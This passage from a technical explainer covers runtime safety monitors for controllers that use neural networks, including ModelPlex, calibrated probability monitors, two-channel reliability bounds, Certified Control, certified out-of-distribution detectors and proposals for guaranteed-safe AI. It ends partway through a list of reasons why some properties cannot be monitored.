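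To derive the condition, the theorem prover starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the old measurements to the new ones. It solves the equation of motion and simplifies the statement until only arithmetic remains, which the monitor then checks on the actual measurements. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes the result as a single proof, done mostly offline, with the measurements supplying the missing parts. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which applies the method to driving rules, says that each new state that passes the check "inherits the safety proof". So if the system starts in a state that the proof covers and every pair of successive measurements passes, the system is safe at every measurement.

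The runtime check takes little computation. For a ground robot that avoids obstacles, the condition on the controller's commands contains 108 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, and the prover took 23 seconds to derive it.

### Checks before and after a command

A monitor that only checked whether the tank had overflowed would always be too late. Mitsch and Platzer therefore derive three monitors:

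- The controller monitor checks the chosen flow before the valves move.
- The model monitor compares the new level with the one the model predicts.
- The prediction monitor checks, before the valves move, that the tank will stay safe until the next decision even if its behaviour deviates from the model by up to a stated amount.

In a simulation of a tank, the controller made a decision every two seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller monitor blocked an excessive flow. Between 12 and 14 seconds, an unexpected extra inflow of 0.05 raised the level. The controller monitor could not detect this because the command was permitted, but the model monitor raised an alarm at 14 seconds. The disturbance was small enough for the fallback to drain the tank in time.

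A large enough inflow would have overfilled the tank before the 14-second check. The prediction monitor protects against this only if the deviation stays within the limit that engineers have assumed. To allow for an extra inflow of at most 0.05 litres per second over two seconds, it must keep 0.1 litres of the tank free. Mitsch and Platzer point out that no safety guarantee is possible if the deviation has no limit.

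Real measurements never satisfy an equation exactly, so the model also needs allowances for sensor error, clock drift and imprecise valves. Suppose the level sensor can be off by 0.1 litres, the clock can run 2% slow, and the flow can exceed the commanded rate by 5%. The largest permitted flow in the 10-litre example then falls from 0.5 to 0.42 litres per second.

A monitor can raise an alarm even when the system is safe. Platzer gives the example of a proof that a dropped ball never bounces above its starting height. The model assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces. A real ball does lose speed, so the monitor rejects its first bounce, although the ball stays below its starting height.

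### Using the condition with a neural network

The condition applies to whatever command the controller produces, so the controller can be a neural network. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) gives the example of a car whose position p must stay positive. At least every T seconds, the controller chooses a new velocity v⁺, which must satisfy the derived condition p + Tv⁺ > 0. If the car is at 3 metres and T is half a second, the new velocity must be above −6 m/s.

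Suppose the network ranks the velocities −8, −5 and 0 m/s in that order. A monitor would reject −8 and hand over to a fallback. A "shield" would choose −5, the highest-ranked permitted action. Engineers can also use a verifier to prove that the network satisfies the condition at every positive position, so its commands need no runtime check.

All three uses still assume that the car moves as the model describes. That assumption can fail even in simulation. Prebet and colleagues studied networks trained in a highway simulator and found that the simulator did not match the specification that came with it. After trying to correct the mismatches, they still found many cases, through verification, in which the networks acted unsafely.

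### Combining probabilities

ModelPlex gives a yes-or-no answer, but a few measurements may not be enough to tell whether an assumption holds. For example, they may not show exactly where a vehicle started or how biased its sensor is. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes monitoring this uncertainty too, because confidence in an assumption can fall before anything unsafe happens.

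Ruchkin and colleagues estimate a probability for each assumption and then combine the estimates:

1. Engineers divide the possible starting states and model parameters into boxes and run a verifier on each. The boxes where the proof succeeds form the overall assumption. The engineers split it into parts that they can monitor, and write a logical formula, such as "A₁ and A₂", that is sufficient for safety.
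2. For each part, they build a monitor that outputs the probability that the part holds, and calibrate it on recorded runs.
3. At runtime, the system combines the outputs according to the formula. For "A₁ and A₂", it can multiply them.

A monitor is calibrated if, for example, its assumption holds in 80% of the cases in which it outputs 0.8. Raw outputs often fail this test. Ruchkin and colleagues correct an output m with Platt scaling:

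m′ = 1 / (1 + exp(c ln(m/(1 − m)) + d)),

where c and d are the values that best fit the recorded runs. With c = −0.5 and d = 0, an overconfident 0.9 becomes 0.75. If the other monitor outputs 0.8, the combined confidence is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6.

### How far the confidence can be from the truth

The combined number estimates the probability that the assumptions hold, but engineers want the probability that the system will stay safe. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the actual frequency. Ruchkin and colleagues prove that when the combined confidence serves as an estimate of safety, this error is at most

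e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

- e₁ is an upper limit on the chance that the real system stays safe in a run that the model cannot produce.
- e₂ is an upper limit on the chance that the system stays safe in a run that the model can produce but that violates the assumptions.
- e₃ is an upper limit on the combined monitor's calibration error as an estimate of whether the assumptions hold.

It may seem odd that staying safe adds to the error. When the assumptions hold, the proof guarantees safety, so

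P(safe) = P(assumptions hold) + P(assumptions fail but the system stays safe).

The monitor estimates only P(assumptions hold). The remaining term, which covers cases like the real bouncing ball, is at most e₁ + e₂.

The bound on overconfidence needs neither e₁ nor e₂. Runs that stay safe even when the assumptions fail can make the monitor's estimate too pessimistic, but not overconfident. If the assumptions are sufficient for safety and the monitor overstates their probability by at most e, it also overstates the probability of safety by at most e. Engineers can therefore limit overconfidence without knowing how the system behaves when the assumptions fail.

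They still need a small e. The limit Ruchkin and colleagues prove for the product of two monitors is 25 percentage points even when both are perfectly calibrated. They have not proved limits for three or more.

### A mountain car and an underwater vehicle

Ruchkin and colleagues tested the method in two simulations of systems controlled by neural networks. In the "mountain car" problem, a car with a weak engine must climb a hill within 110 steps, and it can do so only by first backing up the opposite slope. The state monitor estimates whether the starting position and sensor noise were within the verified set. The motion monitor checks whether the last six observations fit the equations for the gentler of two possible hills. About half of the 2,002 runs used the steeper hill.

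The underwater vehicle inspects a pipeline and must stay between 10 and 50 metres from it for the next 30 seconds. Its state monitor estimates whether its current distance and heading are within the verified set, and its motion monitor checks the last four observations. In about a third of the 194 runs, a stuck fin limited how fast the vehicle could turn.

The table shows how well each monitor predicted safety. AUROC here measures how well a monitor ranks safe cases above unsafe ones.

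| Monitor | Mountain car: calibration error | Mountain car: AUROC | Underwater vehicle: calibration error | Underwater vehicle: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State only | 0.285 | 0.699 | 0.111 | 0.796 |
| Motion only | 0.241 | 0.674 | 0.239 | 0.659 |
| Product | 0.129 | 0.784 | 0.107 | 0.821 |
| Logistic regression | 0.129 | 0.764 | 0.079 | 0.829 |

The product roughly halved the calibration error for the mountain car. For the underwater vehicle, it improved on the state monitor alone by only 0.004, much less than the variation between random splits of the data. Logistic regression, which learns how to weight the two monitors, did better on the underwater vehicle, but it needs recordings of both monitors on the same runs.

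The results are consistent with the bound. When the assumptions failed, the mountain car still succeeded 18% of the time and the underwater vehicle 6%. Adding the product's calibration error for the assumptions to these rates gives limits of 0.267 and 0.169, well above the measured 0.129 and 0.107.

In its worst confidence range, the product overstated safety by about 18 percentage points in both studies. Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors, penalising overconfidence four times as heavily as underconfidence. This removed the product's overconfidence for the underwater vehicle but raised its calibration error from 0.107 to 0.31. For the mountain car, the overconfidence hardly changed, because the motion monitor's predictions above 90% became less conservative. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors as an early warning rather than as the final check on safety.

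### When fog breaks two assumptions at once

The probability that two assumptions both hold equals the product of their individual probabilities only if the assumptions are independent. Ruchkin and colleagues assume independence among cases with the same combined confidence, and report that this was approximately true in their studies. They consider this assumption a conservative simplification unless the assumptions being monitored share a cause of failure. A shared cause can make the estimate too high or too low, depending on the logical formula.

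Suppose a proof about a car relies on error bounds for a camera and a laser rangefinder. Both bounds hold in clear weather and fail in fog, which affects 10% of drives. Each bound has a monitor that estimates the probability that the bound holds. Neither monitor can detect fog, so each always outputs 0.9 and is perfectly calibrated.

| What the proof needs | Confidence if failures were independent | True probability |
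|---|---|---|
| Both bounds hold | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 0.90 |
| At least one bound holds | 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 | 0.90 |

If the proof needs both sensors, the combined monitor overestimates the risk and causes unnecessary alarms. If one sensor is enough, the monitor estimates the risk at 1% when it is actually 10%.

Engineers who don't know how failures are related can use lower bounds that hold in every case. If two assumptions hold with probabilities a and b, both hold with probability at least a + b − 1, and at least one holds with probability at least the larger of a and b. When a and b are both 0.90, these bounds are 0.80 and 0.90. The second bound is no higher than the probability for a single sensor, so it doesn't reflect the benefit of redundancy even where sensors fail independently. A fog detector would help more, because the system could then use separate probabilities for clear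 and foggy weather.

### Which assumptions researchers state

A monitor can include only the assumptions that somebody has identified. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance published between 2014 and 2024. They labelled each assumption by kind, sometimes with several labels. They did not count how many a running system could monitor, but their definitions suggest the following:

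| Kind of assumption | Share of labels | Possible runtime check |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematical form of the model | 35.5% | Indirect, by comparing its predictions with observations |
| The model's accuracy | 14.3% | The same comparison, at the moments when sensors take measurements |
| Existing tools and data, such as simulators and risk maps | 10.0% | Partial, for example by comparing a map with what sensors detect |
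| Sensing and perception | 8.5% | Often needs an independent measurement |
| The environment and other agents | 7.1% | Past behaviour only |
| The permitted set of states | 6.0% | A membership test, allowing for estimation error |

Some sensing assumptions are easy to monitor. Li and colleagues cite a proof by Yang and Ozay that can allow up to k missing measurements in any m consecutive ones, and a simple counter can check that limit. Assumptions about other drivers are harder to monitor. If a proof assumes that the car ahead never brakes harder than 8 m/s², a monitor can detect a violation only once the car has exceeded that limit.

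Researchers seldom state assumptions about neural networks, such as a limit on how quickly the output can change. Engineers can sometimes prove such a limit before deployment, in which case it needs no runtime check. Assumptions about perception are also scarce, and they accompany safety guarantees less often than performance guarantees, even though a missed obstacle can cause a crash. The survey covers published papers with explicit guarantees, so the proportions it reports may not reflect the assumptions that deployed systems depend on. Neither ModelPlex nor a combination of probabilities will check an assumption that a proof leaves unstated. For example, if the proof treats the camera's distance estimate as correct without saying so, the monitor will not check for obstacles the camera missed.

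## Does the check only move the unverified assumption?

A runtime check is meant to remove the assumption that a network will receive only inputs its proof covers. The objection is that engineers must then assume the check is correct, and they may have no better reason to believe that than the original assumption.

Suppose a camera network is reliable only in clear weather, and a novelty detector checks whether each image shows clear weather. The safety argument then depends on the detector catching changes in the weather, rather than on the weather staying clear. The detector is often a neural network too, trained on the same images, and nobody has verified it. It will also be unreliable on some inputs, so it would need another detector to recognise those, which would need one as well, and so on without end.

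Adding detectors doesn't help in the worst case. *GradPCA* (2025) proves that for any detector and any training distribution, there is a distribution of foreign inputs on which the detector does no better than guessing. For example, the detector catches none of the foreign inputs if they all come from the set it accepts. The theorem also applies to ten detectors used together, because a rule for combining their alarms makes them a single detector.

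The objection is also right that some assumption always remains, because the model and the world are different things. In their survey of published guarantees, Li and colleagues describe an assumption as a bridge between a proof about a model and a claim about a deployed system. If A is such an assumption, a monitor for A replaces it with another, A′: "the monitor raises an alarm in time whenever A fails". The useful question is whether A′ is easier to justify than A.

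### What each design still assumes

| Design | What a proof or calculation establishes | What engineers still assume |
|---|---|---|
| Membership test | The property holds for every input in the stored region | The property is the one that matters, the test and the network receive the same numbers, and the deployed arithmetic matches the proof |
| Novelty detector | The score is below the threshold | Inputs on which the network fails have unusual scores |
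| Conformal threshold | The average rate of false alarms or missed alarms is below a limit | New inputs are exchangeable with the recorded ones |
| State-based Simplex switch | The fallback keeps the modelled system safe from every recoverable state | The model of motion is accurate, and the state estimate stays within its error bounds |

Every design also needs an alarm that comes in time and a fallback that works under real conditions.

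Some of these assumptions are easier to check than others. Engineers can confirm that a membership test and a network receive the same numbers by inspecting the program and comparing logs. They can also measure a car's braking on a wet road. But nobody can confirm that all future failures will have unusual scores, because those failures have not happened yet.

### Multiplying a failure rate by a doubt

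Moving trust to a simple component can bring a large, calculable gain. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) develops this argument from a problem at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so it was allowed to fail at most once in every 1,000 times the reactor must shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers could plausibly claim that its design has no faults.

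Littlewood and Rushby call a system "perfect" if it would never fail in a safety-critical way, however long it ran. Let p be the probability that the primary system fails on a randomly chosen demand, and q the probability that the secondary system is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The reactor is in danger only if both systems fail on the same demand.
2. A perfect secondary system never fails, so danger requires an imperfect one.
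3. In the worst case, an imperfect secondary system fails every time the primary one does.
4. Imperfection is a fixed fact about the design and does not vary between demands. A failure of the primary system on one demand therefore does not make it more likely, given p and q.

The two probabilities can then be multiplied:

P(both fail) ≤ p × q = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000.

The same reasoning applies to a network with a membership test. Suppose the two-input network from the first section exceeds its speed limit on one input in 1,000, always outside the verified box. If engineers are 99% sure that the certificate, the box test and the response to an alarm have no flaws, the probability of an unchecked violation is at most one in 100,000 per input.

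The 1% is the probability that the check's design is flawed, not the rate at which the check misses violations. There is a 99% chance that the check never misses a violation and a 1% chance that it may miss all of them. If a manufacturer installs the same check in every car, any flaw in the design will therefore be present across the whole fleet.

### Why two failure rates do not multiply

Fog can make a network and its detector fail together, just as it can with two sensors. If the detector misses 1% of the time, multiplying the two failure rates can therefore underestimate the chance that both fail by a factor of 100.

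Suppose 1% of a car's decisions are made in fog. In fog, the network fails 10% of the time and the detector never raises an alarm. In clear weather, neither makes a mistake. The network's overall failure rate is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, and the detector doesn't work for 1% of decisions. Multiplying these figures gives one undetected failure in 100,000 decisions. The real rate is one in 1,000, because the detector detects none of the failures.

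In general, the probability that two systems both fail is

p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where θ_A and θ_B are the two systems' probabilities of failure on a given kind of demand, and the covariance measures how far they rise and fall together. If the same demands are hard for both systems, the covariance is positive and the product is too low. Littlewood and Rushby point to experiments in which even software versions that separate teams wrote did not fail independently.

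This is why the two-channel argument suits a box test but not a learned detector known to miss errors, like the monitors in the runway study. Such a detector is certainly imperfect, so q is 1 and the bound is p, the network's own failure rate. The detector may still prevent many accidents, but engineers have to measure how often it and the network fail together. By the 3/n rule, supporting a joint failure rate of one in 100,000 takes 300,000 independent demands with no joint failure, compared with 3,000 failure-free demands to support p = 0.001 for the network alone.

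### Where the remaining doubt comes from

Littlewood and Rushby consider values of q between 0.01 and 0.0001 credible for simple, thoroughly analysed software. They admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities, so the numbers express expert judgement. A formal proof is strong evidence of perfection but doesn't guarantee it, because its specification may be wrong.

A misunderstanding at that level can defeat both systems at once. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes, which gives an approximate bound of

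C + p × q.

They suggest 0.00001 for C, in line with a limit that the British nuclear industry places on such claims. Adding C doubles the bound in the example above to 0.00002. Improving p and q to 0.0001 each would reduce their product to 0.00000001, but the bound would only fall to about 0.00001 because of C.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand*, follow up the problem of assessors whose doubts about the two systems are related. Under one rule for this problem, the assessor multiplies the two bounds and adds the two doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that p is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that q is below 0.0001 can then be 85% confident that the system's failure probability is below 0.00000001.

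For a controller that runs continuously, Littlewood and Rushby use a similar formula with failure rates, where the common term covers shared parts such as sensors. Suppose a network fails once in 1,000 hours, q is 0.01, and a sensor that the network shares with its monitor fails once in 20,000 hours. The bound is then about one undetected failure in 17,000 hours, and the shared sensor accounts for five-sixths of it. Giving the monitor its own sensor would lower the bound far more than further proofs about the monitor would.

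Even a perfect monitor may check the wrong thing. In May 1997, an Airbus A300 stalled and began to roll violently. A monitor on board treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and so as a sign of a faulty data connection. The roll rates were real, but the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. It had worked exactly as its designers specified, but they had chosen a poor sign of the fault they wanted to catch. A runtime check that flawlessly tests whether inputs lie in a region has the same problem if the region is the wrong one.

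### A checker of 32 lines

A monitor for a self-driving car is hard to keep simple, because deciding whether the road is clear seems to require the same complex perception that the monitor is supposed to check. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) has the untrusted controller do the difficult work and present evidence for its conclusion. A small trusted checker then examines the evidence.

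The main example uses lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In falling snow, many pulses bounce off snowflakes. A monitor that ignored all nearby reflections would miss real obstacles, while one that reacted to all of them would keep stopping the car. Telling snow from obstacles takes a more complex program, which is harder to verify.

In Certified Control, the controller filters out the snow and selects the readings that show the road is clear. The design calls for the sensor to sign its readings cryptographically, so the controller can choose among them but cannot invent any. A reflection from 30 metres away is physical evidence that nothing blocked the pulse before that point. The checker confirms that:

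- every selected point is at least the car's stopping distance away,
- the points reach from one side of the lane to the other and from bottom to top, and
- the gaps between neighbouring points are no larger than a fixed limit.

If the gaps are at most 10 centimetres wide and 20 centimetres high, no upright rectangular obstacle larger than that in both directions can be within the stopping distance, because it would have blocked at least one of the selected pulses. If the controller mistakes such an obstacle for snow and leaves out its points, the remaining points have too large a gap, and the checker rejects the evidence.

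Jackson and colleagues tested this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for fallen branches. The checker accepted the evidence when only confetti was in the way. When they altered the controller so that it wrongly discarded the points on the cables, the checker blocked the car.

The checker has 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller. Most of the difference comes from two general-purpose libraries, and only 98 of the controller's lines generate the evidence. But a conventional monitor that filtered snow the same way would also rely on those libraries. The team proved the checker's code correct by hand. They also used an automated solver to confirm, for up to 100 lidar points, that passing the checks rules out an obstacle of the stated size.

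The sensor, brakes and low-level controls must still be trusted. The proof doesn't cover tall, thin obstacles, and the checker cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same shape. The checker also takes the lane boundaries as given. Jackson and colleagues built a separate checker for lane markings but had not formally verified it. These gaps are substantial, but people can state them precisely and investigate them one at a time, which is much harder to do with a perception network's unknown errors.

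### When detection is as hard as the original task

Moving the unverified assumption to a runtime check gains little if the check has to solve an equally hard problem. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a result of this kind for images that an attacker has altered.

Many researchers assumed that detecting such images was easier than labelling them correctly. Call a detector robust at distance ε for an image if it labels the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. Tramèr shows how to turn this detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

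1. Run the detector on the image. If it accepts, use its label.
2. If it rejects, search all images within ε/2 of this one for an image that the detector accepts, and use that image's label.

Suppose ε is 8 and an attacker has moved an image by 4. The search covers everything within 4 of the altered image, so it includes the original, which the detector accepts. The search might find a different accepted image first, but that image is at most 4 + 4 = 8 from the original. Within that distance, the detector gives the right label to every image it accepts, so the classifier's answer is right too.

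The classifier is not practical because searching every image within ε/2 is generally intractable for a neural network. The proof therefore does not show that an efficient robust detector would yield an efficient robust classifier, but it does show that no additional training data would be necessary. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classification more than a lack of computing power does, so a claim of strong detection should be as surprising as a claim of strong classification at half the distance.

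By this standard, 12 of the 14 detectors that Tramèr examined had implausibly good results. One had a reported robust accuracy of 75% on CIFAR-10 at a distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with the same accuracy at 1.45. The best classifier at the time reached 30%. Most of the 14 detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, not against an attacker who knew about the detector and tried to fool both it and the classifier. Later researchers broke several of the detectors completely.

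Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any image for which some other image within ε/2 gets a different label. A system that abstains when it cannot prove robustness around the current input efficiently approximates this detector. It also rejects ordinary images if the classifier is not robust on them.

Certified results fit the theory closely. One certified classifier had 39% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value could change by up to 4 steps out of 255, and a certified detector had 37% when the limit was 8 steps. The option to reject inputs therefore roughly doubled the distance covered, but accuracy was still below 40%.

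The theorem concerns small, deliberate changes. It does not apply to fog, new kinds of object or broken sensors, which may be much easier to detect than to handle. It also does not apply to a box test, which only compares numbers with fixed limits and does not check whether an image is an attack.

### Improving the network can weaken its monitor

A separate monitor seems to reduce the testing needed. If a controller creates one dangerous situation per 10,000 kilometres and the monitor prevents 99% of the resulting crashes, the car should crash once per million kilometres. Engineers could measure the two figures separately and reuse the monitor's figure after retraining the controller.

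In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli show that this can fail. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car and saved five versions during training. The monitor contained no machine learning and used lidar instead of the network's sensors. It triggered emergency braking when the car came too close to an obstacle.

The researchers ran each version without the monitor in 2,400 scenarios with varying routes and traffic. They then replayed the runs that ended in a crash with the monitor's braking enabled for the last two seconds. The monitor's coverage is the share of crashes that it prevented. These are the results for the second and fifth versions in traffic with twice the usual number of vehicles:

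| | Second version | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes per kilometre without the monitor | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Monitor's coverage | 75% | 60% |
| Crashes per kilometre with the monitor | 0.173 | 0.204 |

The fifth version drove more safely alone, but the car with its monitor crashed 18% more often. Across all four traffic levels, the average crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. An engineer who assumed unchanged coverage would have predicted 0.107, which is 39% too low.

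Lower coverage is not always bad. Suppose a controller causes 100 crashes, and the monitor can prevent 76 of them. If training eliminates 60 of those 76 and changes nothing else, the monitor prevents 16 of the remaining 40. Its coverage has fallen from 76% to 40%, but the car still has 24 crashes. The car becomes more dangerous only if the new controller causes more crashes that the monitor can't prevent.

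Terrosi and colleagues present the study as proof that the problem can occur, not as an estimate of how common it is. Their car was far too dangerous for real roads, and the five versions came from a single course of training. The method also left out crashes that unnecessary braking might cause. But the results show that a monitor's usefulness can depend on the network even when the monitor uses different sensors and a conventional algorithm.

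An imperfect monitor's coverage can change with the controller, so the monitor needs testing together with the network after every retraining. A perfect monitor would not have this problem because its coverage is 100% with any controller.

### Verifying the detector itself

Another way to stop the regress would be to prove that the novelty detector works. Researchers have proved useful but much weaker results about such detectors.

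Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, start from a detector that rejects images when the classifier's confidence is low. An attacker can often get an out-of-distribution image past this detector by changing it slightly. To rule this out, they calculate an upper limit on the confidence that holds for every image within a small distance of the original.

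They use interval bound propagation, which carries a lower and an upper limit through the network one layer at a time. For example, if a neuron computes 2x − y, x is between 0.4 and 0.6, and y is between 0.1 and 0.3, the result must be between 0.5 and 1.1. Training then lowers the final upper limit on confidence for a large, varied set of images.

In one example, a classifier for the ten CIFAR-10 classes received a picture of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of them. The calculation proved that no change of up to 0.01 per pixel could raise the classifier's confidence in any class above 22.7%. With ten classes, the highest confidence cannot be lower than 10%.

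The guaranteed AUROC in the next table compares the confidence on familiar images with the proved upper limits around foreign ones. It shows how well the detector must still rank them, whatever the attacker does within the permitted change:

| Familiar images | Foreign images | Permitted change per pixel | AUROC without changes | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.03 | 99.7% | 98.1% |
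| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 0.3 | 100.0% | 78.0% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 0.3 | 99.0% | 3.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-100 photographs (other classes) | 0.01 | 85.6% | 42.3% |

A standard network had a guaranteed AUROC of 0% in all four cases. The method works very well when unfamiliar images look quite different from familiar ones, but for similar images its guaranteed AUROC is worse than guessing. An attacker may not be able to lower the AUROC that far, but actual attacks in the CIFAR-100 test reduced it to 48.2%.

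Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, move the proof to a smaller component. Interval limits become too loose in deep networks, which had restricted the earlier method to shallow and less accurate ones. The new method leaves the classifier unrestricted and adds a separate network, the discriminator, that estimates the probability d(x) that an image is familiar. With K classes, the combined probability of class y is

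d(x) × (classifier's probability of y) + (1 − d(x)) × 1/K.

If the discriminator assigns a low probability d that an image is in-distribution, the combined output is close to an even split between the K classes, however confident the classifier is. Suppose K is 10 and interval bounds prove that d stays below 0.2 for every permitted change to the image. The combined confidence is then at most 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28. Only the discriminator needs a proof, so the verified part stays small, as in Certified Control.

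Meinke and colleagues also prove that confidence falls as inputs move far from all the training data, whereas standard ReLU networks become more confident in almost every direction. The guarantee doesn't depend on examples of foreign inputs, but it has limited value for cameras because pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't move indefinitely far from the training data.

Neither method proves that the detector will reject the next foreign image. Each certificate covers only a small ball around one image already known to be foreign. A new foreign image will usually lie outside all of these balls, just as a new familiar image usually lies outside the balls around the training images. Verifying the detector therefore leaves the original problem in place, because the proof still covers only some inputs.

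Calculating the limit around each new image at runtime doesn't solve this. A low limit shows that small changes would not make the detector accept an image it rejects, but it doesn't show that the images it accepts are familiar. Meinke and colleagues also exclude attacks on familiar images, such as a slightly altered picture of a real stop sign. Researchers are still trying to build detectors that are harder to fool, as in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026), but a detector that resists small changes can still accept unfamiliar images.

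### A test for the new assumption

Engineers can judge a runtime check by asking whether its assumption is simpler than the one it replaces, can be checked separately, and is unlikely to fail together with the network.

A box test on sensor readings works well if the property concerns the readings themselves. It uses a few comparisons, engineers can prove the code correct without running the network, and strange readings do not make it less reliable. If the property concerns true distances, the test also depends on the sensor, which the network may use too. The checker in Certified Control has the same strengths but still depends on its lidar.

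A Simplex switch works well if it gets the state from an independent sensor of known accuracy, but poorly if it relies on the camera network it is meant to guard against.

A novelty detector usually does worse because it relies on the assumption that failures will have unusual scores. That assumption covers every failure the network might have, but engineers can test it only on the kinds they already know. A detector trained on the same images as the network may also share the network's blind spots.

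Conformal calibration makes the assumption more precise, but the assumption can still fail for the same reasons as the network. A change in the weather can break exchangeability and also cause the network to fail, so the limit on missed alarms may no longer hold just when the network starts making mistakes.

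## Does the method extend to foundation models?

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data, such as text and images from the internet, and then adapt to many tasks. Some foundation models now control robots or operate software. Runtime region checks work for small networks attached to such a model, but proving how a general-purpose model itself will behave remains a distant goal. Existing monitors for large models rely on statistics. Many robots and some software tasks have safe fallbacks.

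### Proofs about large networks

The size of network that can be verified depends on the proof method. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two general methods, searching for a counterexample and computing bounds layer by layer, still work only on small networks.

Certified networks can be much larger if their designers make them easy to certify. LipNeXt, an image classifier by Hu and colleagues, has versions with over a billion parameters, making it one of the largest networks with proved properties. It can be certified at this size because none of its layers can increase the distance between two inputs, so the whole network can't either, however many layers it has. The proofs establish local robustness but not correctness.

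Text makes even this property hard to define. A small change to every pixel hardly affects a photograph, but deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction. The number of variants also grows quickly as more tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads, are replaced. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 1,000-token prompt has about 100 million variants that differ in one token and about 5 × 10¹⁵ that differ in two. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, nobody has yet developed an adequate mathematical model of this space of variants and of how meaning changes within it.

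Corsi and colleagues avoid these problems by verifying only the small network, which takes the large model's summary vector and the safety readings and chooses the robot's action. The proof might show that the robot never drives forward when a laser reading is below some limit. This would hold for every vector in the certified region, even if the vector misrepresents the scene. But the proof cannot show that the robot is fetching the right cup, because the laser readings contain no information about that.

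### Checking a system against the model in its proof

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a more ambitious kind of proof, about an AI system's effects on the world. It has three components. A world model describes mathematically what the system's outputs would cause, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces the guarantee. The definition sets three conditions:

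1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification "with respect to the world model". This can be a proof, or a limit on the probability of failure.
3. The world model covers all potential future effects relevant to the specification. If feasible, it overestimates the range of what could happen.

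The guarantee therefore depends on the world model being right. Dalrymple and colleagues write that the world model, or the relevant parts of it, "should be auditable or monitorable at run time", because its assumptions may hold only some of the time.

They describe the response to a failed assumption only for a self-driving car. Monitors check whether the car is still within the operational design domain that the world model assumes. If it isn't, the car should "predictively take backup action". As in Simplex, control passes to a backup system, here when the world model's assumptions fail. The backup system has a smaller specification and its own world model with weaker assumptions. For example, the main proof might assume a dry road with visible lane markings, while the backup proof assumes only that the car can brake at 4 m/s².

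The proof may also cover a single output instead of the whole AI system. In one of the paper's examples, a language model translates a program into another programming language. A verifier would check that the new program is equivalent to the old one and free of specified kinds of security flaw. The language model then needs no verified region, because each translation gets its own proof. The difficulty is writing the specification. Equivalence between programs has a mathematical definition, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a rule such as "never give harmful advice" would require a very detailed model of the world.

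They also consider the objection that the world is too complex to model accurately enough, and give three replies.

The first reply is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, which weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in 100,000 and ten steps a second, this bound falls to about 70% after an hour, so the guarantee is correct but too weak to use.

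The paper next replies that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably would itself need accurate predictions, so accurate models must be possible. People might still be unable to inspect such a model. The paper accepts that models of human behaviour may have to give up accuracy to be interpretable, and suggests listing a range of possible human actions and proving that the system is safe under all of them. If the range is wide, however, the system may be able to do very little that is provably safe.

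The last reply is the most convincing. Every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so people can examine and monitor them. But a monitor may detect a wrong assumption too late. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells, not on physics alone. If the model wrongly predicts that a new drug is harmless, the monitor may not detect the error until a patient gets sick.

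### Monitoring objects instead of pixels

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, proposes a way to make such assumptions easier to check. A foundation model converts camera images into a symbolic state, a list of objects with their positions and relations. Monitors then check rules about these objects. For instance, a monitor can check that a delivery robot stays two metres from pedestrians by comparing their positions.

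The perception system would also report a confidence level, the supporting evidence and how long the result remains valid. If it cannot identify something, it should report "unknown". When a check fails, a shield can block or change a single action. For more serious failures, a verified controller takes over and might brake, hover or abort the mission.

The agenda is candid about the limits of such monitoring: "Not every verified property, however, is directly monitorable at runtime." It gives several reasons:

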